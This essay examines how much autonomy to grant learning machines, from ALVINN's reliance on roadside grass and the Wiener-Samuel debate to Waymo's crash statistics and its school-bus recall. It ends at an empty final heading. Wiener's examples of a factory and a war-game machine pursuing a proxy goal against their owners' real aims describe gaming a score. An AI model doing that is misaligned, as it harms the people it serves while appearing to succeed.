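# How Much Autonomy to Grant Machines That Learn Their Own Behaviour

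## What it means for a machine to learn its behaviour and to be trusted with a decision

A learning system is a machine whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error, rather than from rules that a person wrote. Such systems now steer taxis through city traffic, look for eye disease in photographs of the retina and propose molecules that might become drugs. With most older machinery, an engineer could work out what a device would do by studying its design. The engineer of a learning system chooses the learning method and the material to learn from, and the behaviour results from the learning. People therefore have to decide how much the machine may do before somebody checks it, and on what evidence, without a design document from which to work out its behaviour.

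People were debating how much autonomy to grant learning machines before the technology made the question urgent. In 1960, when the most impressive learning machine played checkers, two well-known scientists argued about it.

### Learning from examples

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) is an early learning system small enough to describe almost completely. Dean Pomerleau was working on it in 1991 as a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. His paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains how ALVINN learned to steer a modified Chevrolet van after about five minutes of watching a person drive.

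A neural network multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. ALVINN's input was a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 dots, or 960 numbers. These fed five intermediate units, which fed 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. Leaving aside a few constants, that comes to 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights, which stored everything ALVINN learned about roads.

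Each training example paired an image with a right answer, namely the direction in which the human driver was steering at that moment. Pomerleau did not ask the network to pick out one correct output unit. He asked for a hump of activity centred on the driver's direction, with a target for each unit of

x = e^(−d²/10),

where d is the unit's distance from the correct direction. If that direction fell halfway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, their outer neighbours 0.80, the next pair 0.54, and so on down. Slightly different views of the road then called for only slightly different outputs, which made the task easier to learn. The training procedure, back-propagation, compares the network's output with the target, works out for every weight whether a small increase or a small decrease would shrink the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. About fifty rounds of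 this, over a stock of 200 images, were enough. The van could then steer itself at up to 20 miles an hour, the most its drive system allowed, and could do so on stretches of road that the network had never met.

The training images mattered as much as the arithmetic. An earlier version had trained on 1,200 artificial road scenes, and when those scenes had gentler curves than the test road, the network failed at sharp bends. Real driving also left gaps, because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road and the network would get no examples of how to recover after drifting off it. A long straight would also fill the training set with near-identical images until the network lost what it had learned about curves. Pomerleau therefore shifted every image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction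 to match. With the original, each camera image gave him 15 examples. These replaced ten old examples that the network already handled best and five chosen at random.

In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), Dean Pomerleau recalled that a vehicle steered by his neural network was driving well until one day it came to a bridge and swerved, and he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. In the laboratory, he tested the network with one visual stimulus after another until he found the cause. It had been using the grass along the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and could not do this at the bridge. He gave this account twenty-five years after the event, and it describes a Humvee, whereas the 1991 paper describes a van and does not mention the swerve. But his explanation fits the paper's finding that the network builds detectors for whatever image features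 go along with the correct steering direction, as grass did on the training roads.

In engineering, a system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which someone has approved it. ALVINN's training could not have justified including the bridge in its domain, but nobody had set a limit that excluded the bridge, and the van carried nothing that could detect when it passed such a limit.

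### Learning from reward

Unlike ALVINN, which needed a teacher who already knew how to steer, a system trained by reinforcement learning needs only a score. It tries actions, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. Because nobody has to know the best action beforehand, the method can produce game play, medical treatment or driving that no expert has demonstrated.

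The checkers program that Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, developed in the 1950s is an ancestor of the method. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained that the simplest game-playing machines judge each possible move by a fixed weighting of factors such as pieces gained or lost and freedom to move. A learning machine periodically reviews past games, calculates which weighting would have best matched the won games rather than the lost or drawn ones, and plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that the checkers machines could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of this. McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990), in their obituary *Arthur Samuel*, recalled that Samuel's program also learned from examples in a published guide to checkers, adjusting itself to choose the moves that experts thought good as often as possible.

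In checkers, the score matches the aim because winning is all anybody wants. Elsewhere, the score is usually a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a system can achieve it without giving them what they want. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also described a machine trained to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because nobody would survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while the country was destroyed.

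### Why nobody can read the rules off the program

A reliance on grass would have been quick to find in a hand-written program. Pomerleau compared ALVINN with a German system by Dickmanns and Zapp, which tracked features its programmers had chosen, such as painted lane markings, and drove on the autobahn at up to 60 miles an hour. Somebody could open that program and find the part that deals with lane markings, but no part of ALVINN's program deals with grass. Its code describes multiplication and addition, and would be identical if the network had learned to follow the white line, or had learned nothing at all. What the network has learned is stored in the values of its weights, with any one cue spread over a great many of them. In Scientific American, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi likened looking for such a cue to asking where in the brain the first digit of your phone number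 is stored.

People can learn something about a network by examining its weights. Pomerleau plotted the weights of the five intermediate units in a network trained on a two-lane highway and found diagonal bands that detect the yellow centre line and the white edge line. But people can know what a unit responds to without knowing everything the vehicle will do, and he discovered the role of the grass by experiment. His network had under five thousand weights, while many in use today have billions. Experiments can also produce surprises. In 2014 a team led by Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at the University of Wyoming, showed that networks which sorted ordinary photographs well could classify wiggly lines as a starfish and black-and-yellow stripes as a school bus.

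Samuel's checkers program was easier to interpret than ALVINN because a person had named the factors it weighed. A high weight on mobility meant that mobility counted for a lot. ALVINN worked out its own factors, and much of the present difficulty in interpreting machines that learn comes from that change.

### Three things "learning on its own" can mean

Some systems learn before release and never change again. Others learn before release and change only when the maker issues an update, typically after engineers have collected recordings from use, trained a new version and tested it. Both kinds are frozen during use, meaning that what they encounter does not alter their weights. A continuing learner keeps changing its behaviour in response to what it encounters in use, without a new release for anyone to inspect.

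Nearly all deployed systems whose mistakes could injure somebody are frozen, though most receive updates. A driverless taxi that misjudges a junction is liable to misjudge it in the same way again until the company changes the software. A chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far, but its weights also stay fixed until the next version. Systems that keep learning while in use are common where mistakes do little harm. Services that recommend videos or place advertisements retrain constantly on new clicks, and phone keyboards learn their owners' vocabulary.

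Weights are frozen because a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. If they change afterwards, the result describes an earlier version of the machine. Updates raise a milder form of this problem, since a regulator who approved one release has to decide how far that approval applies to the next. One answer is a change control plan, which the regulator approves in advance and which states how the maker may alter the system and how it will test each change.

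Pomerleau's van is a small example of a frozen system, since it learned for five minutes and then drove on fixed weights. Fixing the weights did not help it at the bridge, because the road could still change.

### Autonomy, trust and evidence

Autonomy is the extent to which a system's decisions take effect without a person approving them first. It is separate from how the system came by its behaviour. At the lowest level, the machine advises and a person acts, as when software flags a scan and a doctor makes the diagnosis. At a higher level, the machine acts but a person can veto the action or take over, as Pomerleau could from the driver's seat. At the highest level, nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect. A thermostat has this level of autonomy even though it has learned nothing, while a network trained on a million scans may only advise.

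In practice, systems move up this scale without anyone deciding that they should. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) described a fear that computers' neat, clean decisions would tempt people to give up making their own. A system meant only to advise is at the top of the scale if nobody ever contradicts it. A human veto can also be ineffective if there is too little time to review the machine's decisions. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, and at 20 miles an hour the van covered about nine metres in that second. Pomerleau could not review the steering commands, only watch for a swerve and react quickly.

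Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the machine, while trustworthiness is a property of the machine in a particular use, which evidence can support or count against. Either can easily exist without the other. Minutes before the bridge, Pomerleau had good reason to feel comfortable with the van, but it was not trustworthy.

Researchers disagree about what the evidence has to include. Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, argued in *Artificial intelligence*, an article from Cambridge's Department of Engineering, that trust would be less of an issue if people could see how a machine reaches its decisions, and that a machine should report when it is unsure. Baldi answers, in effect, that everyone relies on a brain they do not understand. This is a fair point, since examiners license drivers on a road test without examining their brains. But people have much more experience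 of how other people fail than of how networks do. A good record also covers only the conditions that produced it, as ALVINN's spotless record covered only roads with grass.

For some decisions, too, a record would not be enough for the person affected. Andrea Vedaldi, an Oxford computer scientist, imagined a network that accurately predicts breast cancer from tissue that looks healthy to every doctor. The patient would have to decide about surgery without knowing the risk factor.

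Ghahramani's colleague Adrian Weller proposed that systems should monitor their surroundings and, when conditions change, raise an alert or switch to a safe mode. That might have saved ALVINN if the monitor worked, but someone would have to test the monitor too.

Verification is evidence, gathered before or during use, that a system behaves as required. Oversight is the power of people or institutions to watch, correct, restrict or withdraw the system while it is in use. Pomerleau's laboratory tests were verification, though they came after the fact, and his hand on the wheel was oversight. Developers may assemble their evidence into a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They can also automate some oversight with a run-time guard, a simpler and separately checked mechanism that overrides the learned component when that component exceeds set limits.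 Such a guard can act within milliseconds, faster than any human supervisor.

### Wiener, Samuel and the death on Autopilot

In an article in *Science* in May 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that machines may act too fast for people to control them. Wiener was the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but they may understand it too late to intervene, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can notice the danger and brake.

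Wiener did not think an off switch was enough. He compared an operator who has a switch but no timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who falls over because his muscles, though sound, send back no sense of position. He therefore argued that people who start a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

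Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

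The two men were partly talking past each other. Wiener did write about machines coming to dominate their makers, and Samuel's reply is a fair hit at that. But the bottle factory needs no will of its own to ruin its owner. It needs a badly chosen goal and an owner who notices late. And "put in" can mean two things. Pomerleau put the grass into ALVINN in the sense that his method and his images caused the network to rely on it. He did not put it in knowingly, and he could not have told a passenger about it. Samuel's claim is sound on the causal reading and false on the other, and safety depends on the other. (Who should answer for behaviour that somebody caused without knowing it is a legal question as much as a technical one.)

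Burck reported that Samuel conceded that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them, though he put the chance at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night. The same article described the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise letters by strengthening its successful connections. Pomerleau's network came from that line of work, and it was beyond its maker's understanding even though it had only five intermediate units and was far simpler than a brain. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers had done. That was reasonable for the computers of 1981, few of which learned anything.

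In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in a Tesla with Autopilot engaged when a tractor-trailer drove across the road in front of him. Neither he nor the sensors seem to have picked out the trailer's white side against the bright sky. Autopilot assisted a driver, who was supposed to keep watching and take over when necessary, so Cambridge's Department of Engineering overstated the car's autonomy when it called this the first death in a driverless car. By then people had moved from arguing about whether machines might escape control to arguing about how anyone could know when to rely on one.

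Tesla responded that this was the first known death in over 130 million miles driven on Autopilot, compared with one for every 94 million miles driven in the United States. Such a comparison needs a human benchmark, meaning the rate of errors or harm among people doing the same task in the same conditions. The national figure doesn't provide one because it covers all types of roads and cars of all ages, while drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways and in new Teslas. Autopilot's rate also rested on a single death, so a second death the following week would have raised it above the national rate.

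## Waymo's crash record: how many miles are enough

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, publishes much of what Tesla's 2016 comparison lacked. It reports its mileage and crashes, and estimates how often people crash on the same kinds of street. Waymo reports on its safety page that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle (357 fewer) and 82% fewer that injured anybody (841 fewer).

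Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information about a confusing scene, but the software drives. This is near the top of the autonomy scale, and the crash record is the main public evidence for allowing it. That record compares the cars' crashes with Waymo's estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had in their place.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The estimate starts from police crash records and official traffic figures for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road that its taxis use. It excludes freeways because, it says, its cars have driven too few miles on them. The record therefore cannot support a decision for or against freeway driving.

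Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, police across the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi fleet usually has only one of its own vehicles in each crash, so comparing its rate with the national rate of 1.9 crashes would make an average fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

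Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo then divides the recorded injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

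Waymo's side of the comparison comes from the crash reports that the federal Standing General Order requires every operator of driverless cars to file. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. If another driver hits a Waymo taxi waiting at a red light, the crash goes into Waymo's total, just as it would go into the human total if a person had been driving the taxi. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle and those in which the vehicle was legally parked, because police data would not list such a vehicle as involved.

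Some differences remain. Crashes are more common late at night, but the traffic figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how safely the cars drive in it.

### What three serious crashes can prove

A reduction of 55 serious crashes, or 94.8%, implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and that Waymo had 3. The figures for individual cities imply the same Waymo total, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

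Three is a small number, and luck plays a part in small numbers. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would average m crashes over a given distance, the chance of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

If Waymo's true average were 8.77, a count of 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.62, a count of 3 or more would be just as unlikely. The 95% interval for the true average therefore runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both ends by the human benchmark of 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human figure, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This interval accounts for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark, because it treats the 58 as exact.

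The count of 3 may leave out some serious crashes. Waymo requests a police report when its initial filing lists an injury as serious or fatal, and it counts the crash only if the police also recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If no report arrives before publication, Waymo marks the case "unknown". Waymo would not run this check on a crash it first filed as moderate. Even with six serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would still be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

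### Why deaths take so many more miles

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, and a safe fleet may have none for a long time. Even a clean record sets a limit on how dangerous the fleet can be. Suppose that the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile is F. The chance of getting through n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is tiny. To find the largest F that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

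e^(−nF) = 0.05, so nF = ln 20 ≈ 3, and F ≈ 3/n.

If no events occur in n miles, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n per mile. This rule weakens some early claims. In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported no injuries in Waymo's first million driverless miles in California and Arizona. By the rule, the true rate could have been as high as three injury crashes per million miles, which is above Waymo's present benchmark of 1.95 for human drivers in Phoenix.

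Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for deaths at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Their formula for the number of failure-free miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the confidence wanted and R is the chance of getting through one mile safely. With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years for this, without a single death. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, they would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and four centuries.

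Showing that a fleet is only 20% better than people takes about 5 billion miles on RAND's figures. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that RAND and two companies all relied on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For an 80% improvement, the same kind of formula gives about 78 million miles, which cannot be right, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The exact Poisson calculation avoids this error. With either method, large improvements take far fewer miles to show than small ones.

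Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Waymo is now within about 4 million miles of their figure of 275 million miles, roughly a week of driving at its current pace. But it accumulated those miles while carrying passengers, so the evidence arrived years after somebody had to decide whether to release the cars. For Waymo, that decision rested instead on a safety case that the company prepared itself.

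Reaching the mileage does not settle the question of deaths either, because Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed about three people over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of four of Waymo's cities, provides a closer comparison. On non-freeway roads there, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. That rate gives about six involvements over Waymo's distance, though this figure counts every vehicle involved and is therefore higher than a count of deaths.

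Waymo's three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so it has had between zero and three fatal crashes among the cases it has classified. If its cars were as deadly as human drivers, six would be expected, and the chance would be 0.25% of having none, 1.7% of having at most one, 6% of at most two and 15% of at most three. Waymo has not released the actual number, so its record could be either strong or rather weak evidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations test only the kinds of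 fatal crash that people have already had.

### Who wrote the studies

Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed paper behind the safety page. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. It did not find Waymo significantly worse than human drivers in any of them. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Outside researchers judged the method sound in peer review, but that does not mean they recounted the crashes from the vehicles' recordings.

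Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims for damage and injury to third parties. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer claims for property damage than among human drivers, and no claims for bodily injury. By the rule above, the true rate of injury claims could still be as high as 0.8 per million miles, so Waymo's phrase "completely eliminated" is too strong. The second study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which answers most of the suspicion that Waymo does better merely because its cars are new. However, Waymo staff co-wrote both studies. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reported that NAMIC, a trade body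 for American insurers, still wants credible data on losses, including their causes and repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently.

Teoh and his co-authors work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body supported by car insurers, which paid for their study. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They did not use Waymo's benchmark. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Waymo therefore had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% fewer, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

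The comparison depends heavily on which crashes are judged serious enough to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and counting all of them would put their rate well above the recorded human rate. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, and found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor. Adding that share of Waymo's excluded crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

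Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected to comparing 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles because the samples differ so much in size. This is the weakest of the objections, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count, and the interval already allows for it. Waymo gives the example of its 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, where the difference from human drivers would be statistically significant even if the human sample covered only 10 million miles. Small counts do become a problem when researchers divide crashes by type. In the IIHS study, Waymo's three police-reportable crashes with cyclists put its rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% below to 269% above.

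All of these studies rely on data from Waymo. Operators write the crash reports, and IIHS had to use the mileage that Waymo's researchers had published. Operators can also mislead. In 2024, NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise, a rival driverless taxi company that had failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The strongest reply is that Waymo would have had to report about three times its true mileage for its real crash rate to match the human rate. Its 64 crashes would match that rate over about 16 million miles, and it reported 50 million. Hiding injury crashes would mean breaking a federal order, in cases where the other driver, the police and the insurers may all know what happened. Waymo also lists the federal report number of every crash it counts, and anyone can look these up. A subtle bias in how its staff describe a crash is harder to rule out than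 fabrication.

### San Francisco and the empty seats

The choice of benchmark matters more than whether the data are honest. Waymo and IIHS both estimated how often human drivers have injury crashes in the same cities, but IIHS did not correct for unreported crashes. Dividing the IIHS figures by 0.68 to adjust for this makes the two estimates roughly comparable.

| Human-driven vehicles in injury crashes, per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues, as recorded | The same, divided by 0.68 |
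|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.75 | 2.57 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.28 | 1.88 |

The two methods give nearly the same benchmark in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as IIHS's. Most of the gap probably arises because IIHS covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's choice seems better in principle because it reflects the conditions its cars faced. The official traffic figures that IIHS used for San Francisco also jumped in 2024, which IIHS's researchers thought might be an error. Still, with the lower benchmark, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there would be about 64% rather than 90%.

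San Francisco accounts for about 33 of the 58 serious crashes Waymo would expect from human drivers, so this one city could distort the overall result. If Waymo overstated the city's expected serious crashes by the same factor, the total would fall to about 34. Waymo's three crashes would still be a 91% reduction, and the low end of the interval would be at least 74%. The choice of benchmark therefore changes the size of the benefit but not whether there is one.

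A second bias comes from empty cars. A taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all companies that file federal reports, found that somebody was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66% of comparable human ones. Among driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. But Jang's figures measure how bad a crash is once it has happened, and leaving seats empty does not reduce the number of crashes. Waymo's best evidence against this bias is the airbag count, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

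The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) described the human standard as far too low. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would be fairer to those drivers, but nobody records how many miles they cover, so no one can calculate their crash rate in the same way. (Whether beating the average driver is enough is in any case partly an ethical question.)

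### The missing mileage of other companies

Outsiders cannot do these calculations for driverless cars run by Tesla, Zoox or any other operator besides Waymo. In its statement *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS explained that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Hughes also noted that Tesla and Zoox do not share theirs as Waymo does. Tesla's 2016 Autopilot figure is not a substitute, because it covers supervised driving.

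Teoh and colleagues judged that 89 Waymo crashes, 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes between 2021 and 2024 were worth reporting to the police, including those with a safety driver aboard. Zoox's low count might reflect careful driving or few miles driven. The researchers want NHTSA to make every operator report its mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless from supervised miles.

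Jang compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between a fifth and just over half as large depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were hit, while human drivers do both equally often. Both findings fit the idea that these cars rarely drive into things, but they cannot show how often the cars crash, because a bad driver who crashes often could have the same mix. The findings are also mainly about Waymo. Under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of driverless, which counts only crashes reported with no operator listed, 455 of the 456 crashes are Waymo's, because Cruise listed remote operators.

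A regulator can infer very little about other companies from one company's good record. The companies use different software, and the training of one learning system is no evidence that another is safe.

### One average for many versions of the software

Waymo's 271 million miles also come from more than one system, because the company has changed its software and vehicles repeatedly since 2020. Waymo adds all these miles together on its safety page, so the 95% reduction may not hold for every version.

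Waymo replies that dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each part for firm conclusions, and that researchers routinely group even different manufacturers' emergency brakes. It also says, correctly, that recent miles make up most of the total. Tangermann, in *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It's Almost Comical*, gave the total to June 2025 as 96 million miles, so nearly two-thirds of the present figure came in the following year. The reduction in serious crashes that Waymo announced has risen from 91% at that point to 92% at 170 million miles and 95% now. These figures don't independently confirm one another, because each covers the miles counted in the one before it.

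Subtracting one cumulative total from the next gives a better view of the latest cars. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published results for just over 220 million miles, up to the end of March, with 47 fewer serious crashes and 305 fewer airbag crashes than expected. Subtracting these from the figures to the end of June leaves about 51 million miles from a single quarter. Human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes in that quarter, while Waymo's count did not rise. However, recent crashes are the most likely to be waiting for a police report, so the airbag count is safer to use. It rose by roughly 13 against about 65 expected, a reduction of around 80%. The latest versions seem to be about as good as the long-run average.

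The same arithmetic applies to a single software release. By the rule of 3/n, a release needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it beats the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week, so this takes about three and a half weeks if every car runs the new version. For deaths, the 275 million miles would take well over a year, by which time Waymo may have replaced the software. Crash statistics can reveal a bad release within weeks, but they can't be used to approve one before it drives on public roads. For that, Waymo relies on its own tests and safety case, and it says the crash comparison is not meant to establish what is "safe enough".

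Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet with their crash rate would have had none 15% of the time. Atlanta's figures for airbag deployments and minor injuries are more informative, and they agree with those from other cities. Waymo quotes Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, who says this consistency supports the conclusions. It also gives some reason for optimism about the next city, if the weather and roads there are similar. IIHS's researchers warn that their results may not carry over to new locations.

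An average can also hide a specific fault. If the software misreads some unusual situation, every car in the fleet shares the error, which can go on for weeks without visibly changing a rate calculated over 271 million miles. Crash figures leave out dangerous mistakes that don't end in a crash, such as a taxi driving past a stopped school bus when no child steps out.

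## Waymo at school buses and roadworks: repairing learned behaviour

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, is out for children getting on or off. They must wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds the arm away. In September 2025, some Waymo taxis began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. They hit nobody, so the mistakes do not appear in the crash record. From April 2026, other Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes, and the crash record excludes freeways. Waymo changed its software to correct each fault, but more incidents followed each correction.

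### An update that disturbed an old feature

Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps the cars from obstructing "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Waymo described the consequences in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to declare a defect. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the new predictions could make the software classify the car as blocking the bus, and the older feature would then move the car past the flashing lights.

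Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then carried on before the arm had folded back. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street, drove around the front of a bus close to children getting off, and continued down the bus's whole left side. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the news and opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA investigators reasoned that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had very probably done this before.

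Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction on every car between 5 and 17 November. The new software gives staying still for a flashing school bus priority over getting out of its way. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to recall the cars anyway. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, more than three weeks after finishing the repair. It knew of no collisions linked to the fault and of 12 traffic citations, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November.

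Schools had counted more violations. The Austin school district documented 19, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo was also asked to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that they would obey the law.

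### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, reconstructed the scene from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

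The November correction may have worked as intended that morning, since the car stopped and waited until a remote assistant answered its question wrongly. Waymo had traced the original fault to the car's predictions and priorities, and repairing those could not make an assistant more accurate. A run-time guard might have kept the car stopped while its sensors detected a stop arm, but the software sent the question because it had not determined whether one was present. If assistants answer wrongly once in 200 times and the car always follows the answer, its error rate when it asks will be at least one in 200, however good the software becomes. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and a single case cannot show how many of the later violations happened this way.

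On 23 January a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours and, by Waymo's account, suffered minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) set out to examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a street with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars, whether it respected the speed limit, and what it did after the impact. "Appropriate caution" is harder to judge than whether a car obeyed a school bus's stop arm, which is either out or folded away. A careful human driver might also have hit a child who appeared that suddenly. The collision is not evidence that the school bus repair failed.

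### What "most incidents came after the fix" can mean

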